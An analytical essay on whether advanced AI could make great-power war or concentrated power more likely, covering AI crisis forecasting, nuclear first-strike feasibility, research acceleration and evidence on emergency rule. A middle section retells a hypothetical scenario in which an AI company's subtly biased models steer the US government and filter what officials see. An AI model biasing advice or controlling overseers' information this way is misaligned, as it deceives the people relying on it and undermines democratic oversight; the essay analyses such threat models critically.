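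AGI might reduce the uncertainty by modelling how a crisis would develop. It could estimate the economic damage from sanctions, for example, or the chance that a fight between two countries' allies would draw in the countries themselves. Kreps proposes that governments and companies build their own systems, with common standards for assumptions and tests. She does not expect rivals to share one system under the United Nations. If an American system and a Chinese one both predicted that a blockade of Taiwan would probably end in missile strikes, each government would find it harder to believe that the other would back down.

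Kreps acknowledges that a country that opened its AI programme to observers might fall behind one that kept its work secret, and that China might decide that secrecy was worth more. She also warns that shared systems could make the same mistakes, and that small errors could build up over a long chain of decisions. She suggests that states could still show some restraint without intrusive inspections, by letting others track their computing power and energy use and audit their hardware.

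Her argument assumes that important governments can already see roughly how far their rivals have got, but competition gives them reason to hide their progress. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If that timeline is right, the world could spend decades in the uncertain period she considers most dangerous, with less capable systems adding to the confusion.

Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably predict complicated political events, such as whether the United States and China will fight in a particular year, because too many small and invisible interactions affect the outcome. Kreps can reply that leaders need only rough probabilities. Leaders would still have to trust those probabilities, though, and an enemy would have a strong reason to interfere with a forecasting system that influenced decisions about war. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns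 that attacks which disrupt or manipulate military AI could undermine stability, and that researchers have given this risk little attention.

Even accurate information can lead to war. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the American security think tank CSIS, points out that a state that can process more information is more likely to notice windows of opportunity and risk. A government with a forecast that a rival will be unbeatable in two years has a reason to act before then.

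Better information can make war either more or less likely, as the earlier example of two states that share a stake of 100 shows. Suppose war would do 20 units of harm to the weaker state. If that state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will soon become dominant, waiting is worth 45 and fighting is worth 30, so it stays at peace. Now suppose it can use an AI to find out for certain whether the danger is real. In one case out of ten, it learns that waiting is worth nothing and attacks, so better information has raised the chance of war from zero to 10%.

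If the state initially put the chance of what it fears at 60%, waiting would be worth only 20, and it would attack whether or not the fear was justified. Perfect information would then lower the chance of war from 100% to 60%. Kreps's argument therefore works best when governments are more frightened than they should be, and acting on it could do harm when they are complacent. Better information also doesn't solve the commitment problem.

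A small group that controls the forecasts could also choose which ones to disclose. For example, a president whose AI warned of a foreign attack could show the legislature only the predictions that justified emergency powers. Nobody without a comparable system could check them.

### Gaining control without a war

This sort of control over what people believe is central to a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours in which company executives come to dominate the United States without using armed force.

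In 2029, a company called Apex AI builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its rivals are only months behind, and the American government fears that China will use its industry to catch up. The government therefore merges the country's AI development into a secret programme, Project Fortress, under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

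By 2032, AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with a rival, which would give the new company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that if he blocks the merger, China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse, so he drops the idea. The models all run on Apex technology and are subtly biased towards the company, but no one else's AI is good enough to detect the bias.

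By 2035, the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. AI systems under the executives' influence write most of the council's proposals, evaluate them and decide what information the other members see. The executives could take over the council by force and dictate terms to other nations, "but they don't need to".

For the executives, this is much better than a war. They risk no cities or factories, and soldiers and officials never face an obvious moment when they have to choose a side. The executives might not even need to break the law openly, in which case they would concentrate power without seizing it. Although a scenario cannot show that any of this is likely, it does show that fighting might add little to their control.

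80,000 Hours also describes ways in which wealth alone could give a company or country a large degree of control. Governments that depend on tax from AI companies would have less reason to care about voters whose labour was no longer worth much. A company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI might eventually become richer than the rest of the world combined. But at the scenario's growth rate of about 20% a year, the United States would need roughly 31 years to go from a quarter of world output to 99%, even if other economies did not grow, so other countries would have a long time to object.

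The quiet route depends much more on persuasion than a war does, and here the sceptics' arguments conflict. If Weisiger is right that no message can make people act against their core interests, propaganda will not pacify a conquered country, but it may not give Apex control of the American government either. RAND tested a related question in seven more of the crisis exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited anger about AI and job losses. They concluded that such a campaign works because its audience already distrusts the government and AI companies, not because its messages are convincing. This is only suggestive evidence that a group could exploit existing divisions more easily than it could create agreement.

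The scenario also relies on fear of conflict. Concern about China leads the government to create Project Fortress and later helps Apex overcome the president's objections. If nobody believed the country was in a dangerous race, the executives would have much more trouble getting seats on the council or keeping its work secret. The quiet route may therefore need a threatening enemy, even without a war.

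### When quiet methods stop working

A group that preferred peaceful methods might turn to force if somebody challenged it. Suppose some executives think they have a 70% chance of keeping control quietly and a 20% chance of taking it by force. They will avoid force. But if an investigation exposes what they have done and cuts their chance of succeeding quietly to 5%, force becomes the better option, although its chance of working is still 20%. They would be especially ready to try it if they expected to go to prison otherwise.

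80,000 Hours suggests that a power grab could be the final step after power has already become very concentrated. It also warns that as the stakes rise, powerful people may take risky bets to avoid losing to a rival, or may try to seize power only because they think others are about to. So a process that begins peacefully may not end peacefully. The kind of force a group could use depends on who is in it. Company executives do not command an army and cannot easily start a foreign war, while a president facing election defeat may be able to start one within days.

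Some people also cannot use the quieter routes. Military officers have weapons but usually do not control an AI company, and the leaders of a country that is falling behind cannot hope to outgrow the rest of the world economically. Force may be the only route available to them, even if it is a poor one.

The argument that there are easier ways to gain power than war works best against the idea that a group with a large lead in AI would deliberately start a catastrophic one. It is much weaker if the war begins for some other reason, such as a rival's fear of that lead. The group would then only have to decide whether and how to use the emergency, since the war would already be under way.

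## Whether a lead in AI could become a disarming first strike

Anyone who hoped to use AI to win a world war would have to stop nuclear-armed rivals from firing back. Their lead in AI would have to be large enough, and last long enough, to produce working weapons that could disable nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces at about the same time.

### How large a lead could become

The leading AI developers do not seem to be very far ahead of the rest. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), notes that only a few countries produce the most capable models but many groups are close behind. It adds that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so whoever reached one important threshold first would probably reach many others first too.

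*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that give a rough idea of how many months behind a close rival might be. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI by about two-thirds a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. The effective computing power of a developer that benefits from both grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a rival with the same methods and half as many chips is between three and four months behind, and one with a tenth as many is about a year behind.

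This is only a guide, since estimates of yearly progress in algorithms range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. A rival that doesn't know the leader's methods would be further behind than one would estimate from its chips alone. Good spies would bring a rival closer to the leader, and Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

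A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI greatly sped up research, and developers say it has begun to. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each of its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about how to proceed in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

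These are companies' accounts of their own products. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and a share that starts near zero can grow 100-fold and still be small. Cunningham and colleagues, who compiled these figures, think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times.

The economists ask whether gains like these could produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds researchers or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and that research produces better algorithms. They multiply the strengths of the links in this loop to find out whether it speeds up or fades. If the product is more than 1, each round of progress leads to a larger one.

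Two of the three links have rough estimates. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so a 1% increase in effort seems to raise efficiency by about 1%, which gives the first link a strength of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining results from many tests into one score. On this scale, the link from algorithms to capability has a strength of about 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

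The last factor in the product is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. The product exceeds 1 only if each point adds more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up programming at all. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. A 15% gain per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold. The same calculation with METR's survey figures gives a gain of only 2% to 4% per point.

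So the loop was probably not self-sustaining over this period as a whole. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has been growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Several bottlenecks could still stop it. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An AI that thinks of ideas faster still has to wait for chips to test them. Progress may also come in spurts. If half the computing used in training went to a process that AI could not improve, eliminating the other half would only double efficiency.

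The most important limit on what a lead in AI could do in a war may be that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues describe a *narrow* acceleration, in which AI gets much better at software, mathematics and AI research while less tidy fields lag behind. In that case, a state could have an enormous lead on the usual AI tests but be hardly any better than its rival at finding submarines.

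### From a lead to a weapon

Research could become much faster for a while even without a self-sustaining acceleration. If a state has a four-month lead and its AI does research ten times as fast as people do, it would complete 40 months of research at the human pace before its rival reached the point where the leader started.

The leader would also have to build and field the weapons within its four-month lead. If building them would normally take 24 months, and AI sped it up tenfold, as it did research, building would take 2.4 months. That would leave time for 16 months' worth of research at the normal pace. But factories, flight tests and crew training are unlikely to speed up that much. If AI only doubled their speed, building would take 12 months, and the weapons would be ready at least eight months after the rival had caught up in AI.

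More generally, suppose the research for a weapon would take *R* months at the ordinary pace and building it would take *B* months. If AI multiplies the speed of research by *k* and the speed of building by *m*, the weapon is ready within a lead of *L* months only if

*R*/*k* + *B*/*m* ≤ *L*.

At ten times the normal speed, 20 months of research would take two months, which is half of a four-month lead. A 24-month building programme would then have to run 12 times as fast as usual to finish in the two months left.

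A rival that caught up in AI would still have to build the attacker's weapons, and might stay four months behind. But it would not need to copy them if it could find a way to hide from them, which may be quicker, and it could start as soon as it noticed the attacker's programme.

In his paper for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suspects that the country that gains most militarily will be the one that uses AI to make its arms industry much more efficient, because building takes so long. Doing this would require settling many disputes between people and organisations, which he thinks depends more on a country's institutions than on its AI. Many of the national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed also considered adoption decisive, including Danzig, the former Navy secretary, who compared AI that can't be adopted to a feast for someone whose jaw is wired shut.

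Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need no factory and depend on the kind of software work at which AI is improving fastest. A state with a lead of only a few months would have a better chance of disrupting a rival's command network than of building a worldwide system to track its submarines.

Forecasts made before the latest coding systems were released do not suggest that a tenfold acceleration is close. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would become three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median 8% chance.

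AI companies could settle much of this by publishing data they already have, such as how fast their algorithms have improved since 2024 and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI. A trial that randomly gave some researchers a newer model and others an older one would directly measure how much the newer model adds to research, which is still unknown. If each point on the index repeatedly added more than 15% to research, a lead might start to grow by itself.

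It would also help to know how long a rival, or a model whose weights anyone can download, takes to match the leader's best internal system. A lengthening delay would support the view that leads grow. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output a country can sustain and how quickly its government could redirect that output in an emergency. For weapons, the best evidence would be the time from first design to fielded equipment in programmes that rely heavily on AI. If that still takes many years while AI leads last months, most research done during a lead will come too late for a first strike.

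### What a strike would have to disable

An attacker could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, cut the networks that carry launch orders, or intercept the missiles that survive. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described these three options in an interview with 80,000 Hours. An attacker would probably combine them, because each kind of weapon has a different weakness.

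Missile silos are easy to find because they cannot move. They are built to withstand anything short of a nearly direct hit, and their missiles can launch faster than any others in the arsenal. An attacker therefore has to destroy them before the defender detects the attack and launches. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a submarine-launched missile on a low path can travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, which leaves the defender very little time to decide whether to launch.

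Russia and China also have mobile launchers, large trucks that carry missiles and hide under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting. A truck is easy to destroy, but only if the attacker knows where it is when the weapon arrives. Pimpale expects a large constellation of radar satellites to show where the trucks are at any time of day and in any weather.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A single one may carry as many as 200 warheads, and Winter-Levy thinks an attacker probably couldn't achieve any meaningful victory if even one escaped.

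AI might pick out a submarine by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Pimpale adds that satellites with lasers might detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would provide only occasional sightings and that drones would have to follow the submarine between sightings. Winter-Levy doubts this would work across a whole ocean. Most underwater drones cannot stay at sea for long, an enemy can sabotage sensors in contested waters, and a cheap loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine can create a false target.

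Pruet and colleagues imagine that, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would then begin its first patrol, with detection science already fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the submarine's life.

The OpenAI researchers offer this as an illustration and do not predict when it might happen. It has some basis in research, since scientists already use AI to separate magnetic signals from noise. AI may also help them discover superconductors that would make sensitive detectors easier to use at sea, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. But even after a century of laboratory progress, a country would still have to deploy sensors in the ocean, and the same AI could help engineers make submarines quieter. The example gives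 more reason to worry about whether submarines can stay hidden over decades of service than about a sudden strike.

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but it did not launch a first strike. Better submarine tracking is not enough for a disarming strike, because the attacker has to find every submarine as well as the missiles on trucks and in silos.

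An attacker might get around this problem by disabling command networks, since weapons that never receive an order may never be fired. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that fast autonomous weapons might knock out command centres before anyone could respond. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that, as far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch, so an assassination could delay retaliation until it was clear who was in charge.

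They nevertheless think that nuclear arsenals might resist AI quite well, partly because the technology is old. The first atomic bombs contained no computers, and missiles can work with equipment that engineers of the 1950s would recognise. The weapons are not connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly. Fearon adds that a cyberattack on the command system would probably disrupt it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

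### How many weapons would survive

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, three survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
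| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Even if an attacker is almost certain to destroy any particular weapon, it may still be almost certain to miss at least one. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 300 weapons, it would need to keep its chance of missing each one to about 1 in 5,800.

Missile defence makes a disarming first strike easier. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each weapon and can intercept 90% of those that survive, the chance that a given weapon reaches its target falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. For an arsenal of about 300 weapons, the chance that none gets through rises from 5% to 74%. A defence that a full attack would overwhelm could therefore still be very useful against the few weapons left after a first strike.

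These odds affect whether a strike looks worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify one:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

Here *π* is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is what the attacker loses by attacking, whether or not the strike succeeds. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with a 5% chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth at least 1,920. That minimum falls to about 36 with a 74% chance of success and about 4 with a 97% chance.

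The formula treats waiting as neutral, but a leader who expected to be conquered would accept worse odds. The paper also argues the race to AGI lacks this restraint, because nobody could retaliate against the winner. But this assumes the winner could overcome the other side's nuclear weapons, which is the point in dispute.

### Why one shared failure could decide everything

The table assumes that whether one weapon survives or is destroyed is independent of what happens to the others, which would not be true in a real war. The weapons share a command network and a warning system, and the attacker's sensors and missiles share software. One failure can therefore affect hundreds of weapons at once, and it can help either side.

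Suppose instead that the attacker's plan works perfectly 99% of the time and fails completely 1% of the time. Each weapon still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still three. But the chance that none survives rises from 5% to 99%. There is also a 1% chance that the attacker faces all 300.

A cyberattack on a command network works partly in this way. Suppose it has a 30% chance of preventing every launch for long enough to destroy the whole arsenal. If it fails, the attacker still has a 99% chance of destroying each weapon, which gives a 5% chance of destroying them all. The chance that nothing is fired back is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 33%. This is far better for the attacker than 5%, but retaliation still follows about two times out of three.

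A single failure that affects many parts of the attack can also ruin it. If there is a 10% chance that the defender notices the preparations and launches in time, the strike cannot succeed more than 90% of the time, however accurate its weapons are. Pimpale's plan has a weakness of this kind, because the same satellites would find both the submarines and the mobile launchers. A defender that blinded those satellites could hide much of its arsenal at once.

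An attacker would also struggle to estimate any of these probabilities. It could test one missile against one silo many times, but it could not rehearse an attack on a whole arsenal against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success for a plan with thousands of uncertain steps. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A leader who had replaced sceptical generals with loyal AI advisers might be easier to convince, but that would not make the strike more likely to work.

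### Whether defenders could keep up

Fearon believes that the strategic effects of nuclear weapons would survive AGI. In earlier wars, an attacker had to defeat an army before it could destroy the cities behind it. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities without winning a battle, so it can make invasion unbearable even for a much stronger opponent. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more may bid a higher risk of nuclear war.

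This would still be true if AI made one country enormously rich. To escape it, that country would need a reliable disarming first strike or an almost perfect defence, and Fearon thinks defenders have too many ways to prevent either. They could:

- isolate command systems more strictly from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes
- build decoys and move real weapons at random
- hide weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits
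- smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's own country, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

One suggestion is that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean on its own.

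Some of these measures are cheap. A decoy can cost much less than the weapon it protects, and a printed code table costs almost nothing. Fearon argues that countermeasures are numerous and effective, but he also warns that restoring a secure second strike could be expensive and dangerous. In Goldstein and Salib's examples, a frightened state might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless somebody regularly tells it not to. It might also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Missile defence would be useless against that threat, but an accident could kill people all over the world.

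Pimpale's main reply is that AI could remove the rival state's cost advantage. If the rival can build a missile for $1 million and the leading state's interceptors cost $10 million each, the rival easily wins the competition. But he expects AI to cut the leader's costs for designing and making military equipment by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, while the rival's costs stay the same. The leader could then build satellites and interceptors faster than the rival could add silos and submarines.

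His own figures make this look optimistic. At the two American rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that work free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require removing about 70% to 80% of the cost of producing and launching rockets. Pimpale expects some savings there too, because part of that money pays engineers and some components cost far more than their materials. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can sell for over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

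His example assumes even more, because the price of an interceptor would have to fall a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. That could be enough for an attacker that had already destroyed most of the missiles on the ground, but interceptors would not stop a bomb hidden in a shipping container.

The argument about cost is strongest if the defender does not respond for years. The satellites and tens of thousands of space-based interceptors that Pimpale describes would take a long time to build, and everyone could see the launches. Fearon admits that the speed of a response depends on politics and organisation, so a government that ignored the warning could become vulnerable. Lalwani thinks a very rapid AI takeoff might also leave a rival no time to adapt. But a faster takeoff would also give the leader less time to build this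 equipment.

A lead of months is most likely to produce a cyberattack with uncertain and temporary effects. Building the physical systems for a disarming strike would require a lead of many years over a slow opponent. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI makes it somewhat more likely to succeed. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the same fear to make nuclear powers take ambiguous warnings more seriously.

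A state with a large lead in AI might gain a lot even if it could not disarm its nuclear rivals. Goldstein and Salib expect such a state to win proxy wars much more easily, because nuclear powers rarely risk their own cities over another country's territory. If the United States lost the AI race, it might no longer be able to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still defend American territory.

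Exercises could show whether the parts of a disarming strike were becoming easier, though they couldn't prove that the strike would work. The clearest sign would be if a navy could track all its own missile submarines for months, in bad weather, while their crews used decoys. An army could run the same test with its mobile launchers. A country's own hackers could try to block its launch orders and measure how long the disruption lasted. Fearon's view would look right if the defenders kept escaping or recovering quickly, and Pimpale's would if they failed repeatedly even after improving their methods.

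Governments would keep most of these results secret, but outsiders could still compare the prices of interceptors, missiles and decoys, and watch for large new constellations of radar satellites. They could also track what nuclear powers do with their own weapons. A state that moved its submarines into lakes or gave more officers the authority to launch would show that it no longer trusted its second-strike capability.

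## Whether war and emergency rule put power in few hands

Even if a disarming first strike is impossible, an emergency could help a leader seize power by weakening the people who could stop the takeover, such as judges, legislators and soldiers. Many elected leaders have used emergency powers to make themselves autocrats. But the two world wars left ordinary people in several democracies with more political power, apparently because governments had needed so many of them to fight.

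### Democracies under emergency rule

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their data come from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that asks more than 3,000 experts to rate how democratic countries are. As they explained in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they used the ratings to identify 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They then compared these cases with records of declared emergencies, allowing for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

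The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier version of the study, put the increase at 59%. The increase is also relative. If 4 in 100 democracies would normally start to decline in a given year, a 75% increase means that 7 in 100 would do so under an emergency. Most would still not decline, but those that do seldom recover. In the 2019 version, 86% of democracies that declined significantly during an emergency eventually collapsed.

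The main difficulty is that leaders who mean to seize power also declare emergencies. Suppose 100 democracies declare an emergency and 100 do not, and that seven leaders in the first group and four in the second would undermine democracy with or without one. If democracy declines only in those eleven countries, decline will be 75% more common under an emergency, even though the emergencies caused none of it. Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth, but they cannot observe its leader's intentions. The 2019 paper acknowledges that an emergency may be a sign that a democracy is already in trouble, as well as a cause of further harm.

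Turkey's state of emergency probably sped up a democratic decline that had already begun. Tortolini (2026), in *State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding*, dates the start of the decline to 2011, five years before the failed coup that led President Erdoğan to declare the emergency. The emergency let him issue decrees with the force of law. According to Good Authority, his government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut down 1,500 civil groups. He probably could not have done all this so quickly through ordinary legislation.

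The cause of the emergency also matters. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found a link between democratic decline and emergencies over domestic events that people had caused, but none for emergencies over natural disasters. This suggests that emergency powers are not dangerous in everyone's hands. One explanation for the difference is that leaders can choose whether to treat protests as an emergency but cannot choose when an earthquake happens. Another is that protests and terrorism give leaders enemies to lock up. Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where the highest court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

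Leaders may also have some choice about foreign conflicts. *Emergency Powers in Democracies and International Conflict* (2019) reports that democracies whose constitutions give the head of state strong emergency powers are more likely to enter conflicts, and much more likely to declare an emergency in response to an international conflict. Dangerous surroundings could explain both the powers and the conflicts. The study tries to rule this out by using the level of detail in a country's constitution, which affects emergency powers but probably has no direct effect on whether the country fights. This evidence is suggestive, but most leaders who gain powers from a conflict presumably did not start it for that reason.

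Even an emergency abroad may be enough to concentrate power. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of its research on five troubled democracies describes how Hungary's government ruled through successive, sometimes overlapping emergencies from 2015. The first was over migration, followed by COVID-19 and then the war in Ukraine, in which Hungary was not fighting. The emergency powers were often unrelated to the crisis. The researchers chose countries that had already become less democratic, so their work shows how leaders exploit emergencies but not how often they do.

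### Civil wars, foreign wars and victories

Some governments fight wars without declaring an emergency, so the effect of war is a separate question. *War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) compares countries that took part in 135 armed conflicts since 1948 with countries that stayed at peace, from five years before each conflict began until ten years after. Democracy fell by about 3% at the start of a conflict and was 13% lower a decade later, although the median conflict lasted only three years.

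Before the fighting, the countries that went to war had, if anything, been democratizing slightly faster than the others, which makes it less likely that the decline was coming anyway. After the fighting began, governments censored the media more, purged more judges and restricted freedom of association. The chance that a new leader would take office by irregular means, such as a coup, rose by ten percentage points in the first year, from a usual level of 3.8%. Some of that rise may reflect coups that started civil wars, since yearly data may not show which came first.

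The average hides very large differences between conflicts:

| Conflict | Democracy ten years after it began, compared with countries at peace |
|---|---|
| All conflicts | 13% lower |
| First conflict for the countries involved | About 30% lower |
| Civil war | About 16% lower |
| War between states | No decline |
| Conflict that the country won | Nearly 40% lower |
| Conflict that the country lost | No decline |

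The result for wars between states is evidence against the view that a foreign war gives good cover for a takeover. But only about 30 of the 135 conflicts were wars between states, and a conflict needed just 25 battle deaths a year to count. None was a war between great powers that threatened the survival of both, so we can infer little from the finding about a world war.

The result for winners is more worrying. Benmelech and Monteiro suggest that victory makes a leader popular, strengthens the security forces and lets the government portray its critics as unpatriotic. Defeat often brings in new leaders. But most of the conflicts were civil wars, so winning usually meant defeating domestic opponents. Only about a third of the conflicts had a clear winner, so the estimate of nearly 40% may also be imprecise.

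Benmelech and Monteiro also tested the argument a wartime leader is most likely to make, that the country cannot win unless it gives up some of its freedoms. They found that governments that became more autocratic during a conflict were no more likely to win it. Lasting damage was concentrated in democracies with weak states, which they identify by low government spending as a share of the economy. This is mildly reassuring about the richer democracies that lead in AI, but a strong state also gives a would-be dictator more to take over.

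### When governments needed millions of soldiers

Large wars can also force rulers to share power. From the late eighteenth century, states replaced mercenaries with conscripts, who had to be willing to fight. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes an argument by the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni that elites responded by providing more public services, taking less for themselves and encouraging people to feel they belonged to one nation.

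The best evidence is about taxes. Scheve and Stasavage (2012) asked whether governments began taxing large inheritances heavily because more people could vote or because they had mobilised the population for war. They compared tax changes in countries that mobilised with those in countries that did not, and found very strong evidence that mobilising for war had an effect and little evidence that wider voting rights did.

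Income taxes followed the same pattern. According to *Taxation as Compensation*, The New Rambler's review of the two researchers' later book, the average top rate in the richer countries that mobilised for the First World War rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. In similar countries that did not mobilise, it rose from 10% to 17%. The Second World War had a smaller effect, partly because taxes were already high and countries that stayed out raised theirs too.

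Expensive wars that few people fought did not have the same effect, according to Good Authority's account of the research, so cost alone does not seem to explain it. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) quotes a study by Juliana Londoño Vélez that found substantial increases in top tax rates after wars in which more than 2% of the population served. The argument that persuaded voters was about fairness. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) quotes David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, who said in 1914 that with millions volunteering to risk their lives, men who could not volunteer "are not going to grudge a fair share of their possessions".

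Voting rights often followed military service too. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, many of whom had fought without the right to vote, and to most women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was conscripting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. But voting rights also expanded without a war, as when women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893.

A mass army also does not guarantee that people will gain anything. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both mobilised many millions of soldiers and remained dictatorships. A ruler's need for soldiers gives them something to bargain with, but they can use it only if they can organise, vote or refuse to serve. Both governments shot deserters and banned opposition parties.

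### How an automated military would change the bargain

Suppose winning a war is worth 100 to a government, and it has a 60% chance of winning if its people cooperate and a 10% chance if they don't. Their cooperation is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the government, which should be willing to make concessions worth up to 50 to get it. Now suppose machines do nearly all the fighting, and popular resistance would reduce the chance of winning only from 60% to 58%. Cooperation is now worth 2, so the government has almost no reason to make concessions.

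Technology has already moved some way in this direction. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) collected data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by moving and supplying enormous numbers of soldiers, and that long-range precision weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth century. According to Canadians for Tax Fairness, an advocacy group, Scheve and Stasavage believe that wars fought by fewer people have made appeals to equal sacrifice less persuasive.

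But most countries that gave up conscription did not become dictatorships. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and still holds competitive elections. Citizens of a rich democracy have other power because the government needs them to work and pay taxes. Its professional soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order. An automated army would therefore be most dangerous if AI also did most of the work in the civilian economy. But even if the government still depended on human taxpayers, replacing soldiers with machines would immediately remove the soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

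### Why the United States did not become a garrison state

Fears that military technology would put power in few hands are much older than AI. In 1941, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described a possible future in which permanent danger turned modern countries into *garrison states*, where "specialists on violence" were the most powerful group. He thought bombers made this plausible because they put civilians in as much danger as soldiers and so gave governments a reason to demand obedience from everyone. The rulers would be officers who could also manage factories and public opinion. They would make work compulsory, and elections would disappear or lose their meaning.

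In the United States, civilians stayed in control and elections continued throughout the Cold War, although the conflict might have concentrated power in few hands. The country faced a hostile nuclear power for four decades, kept a large standing army in peacetime for the first time, and investigated the political loyalty of its own officials.

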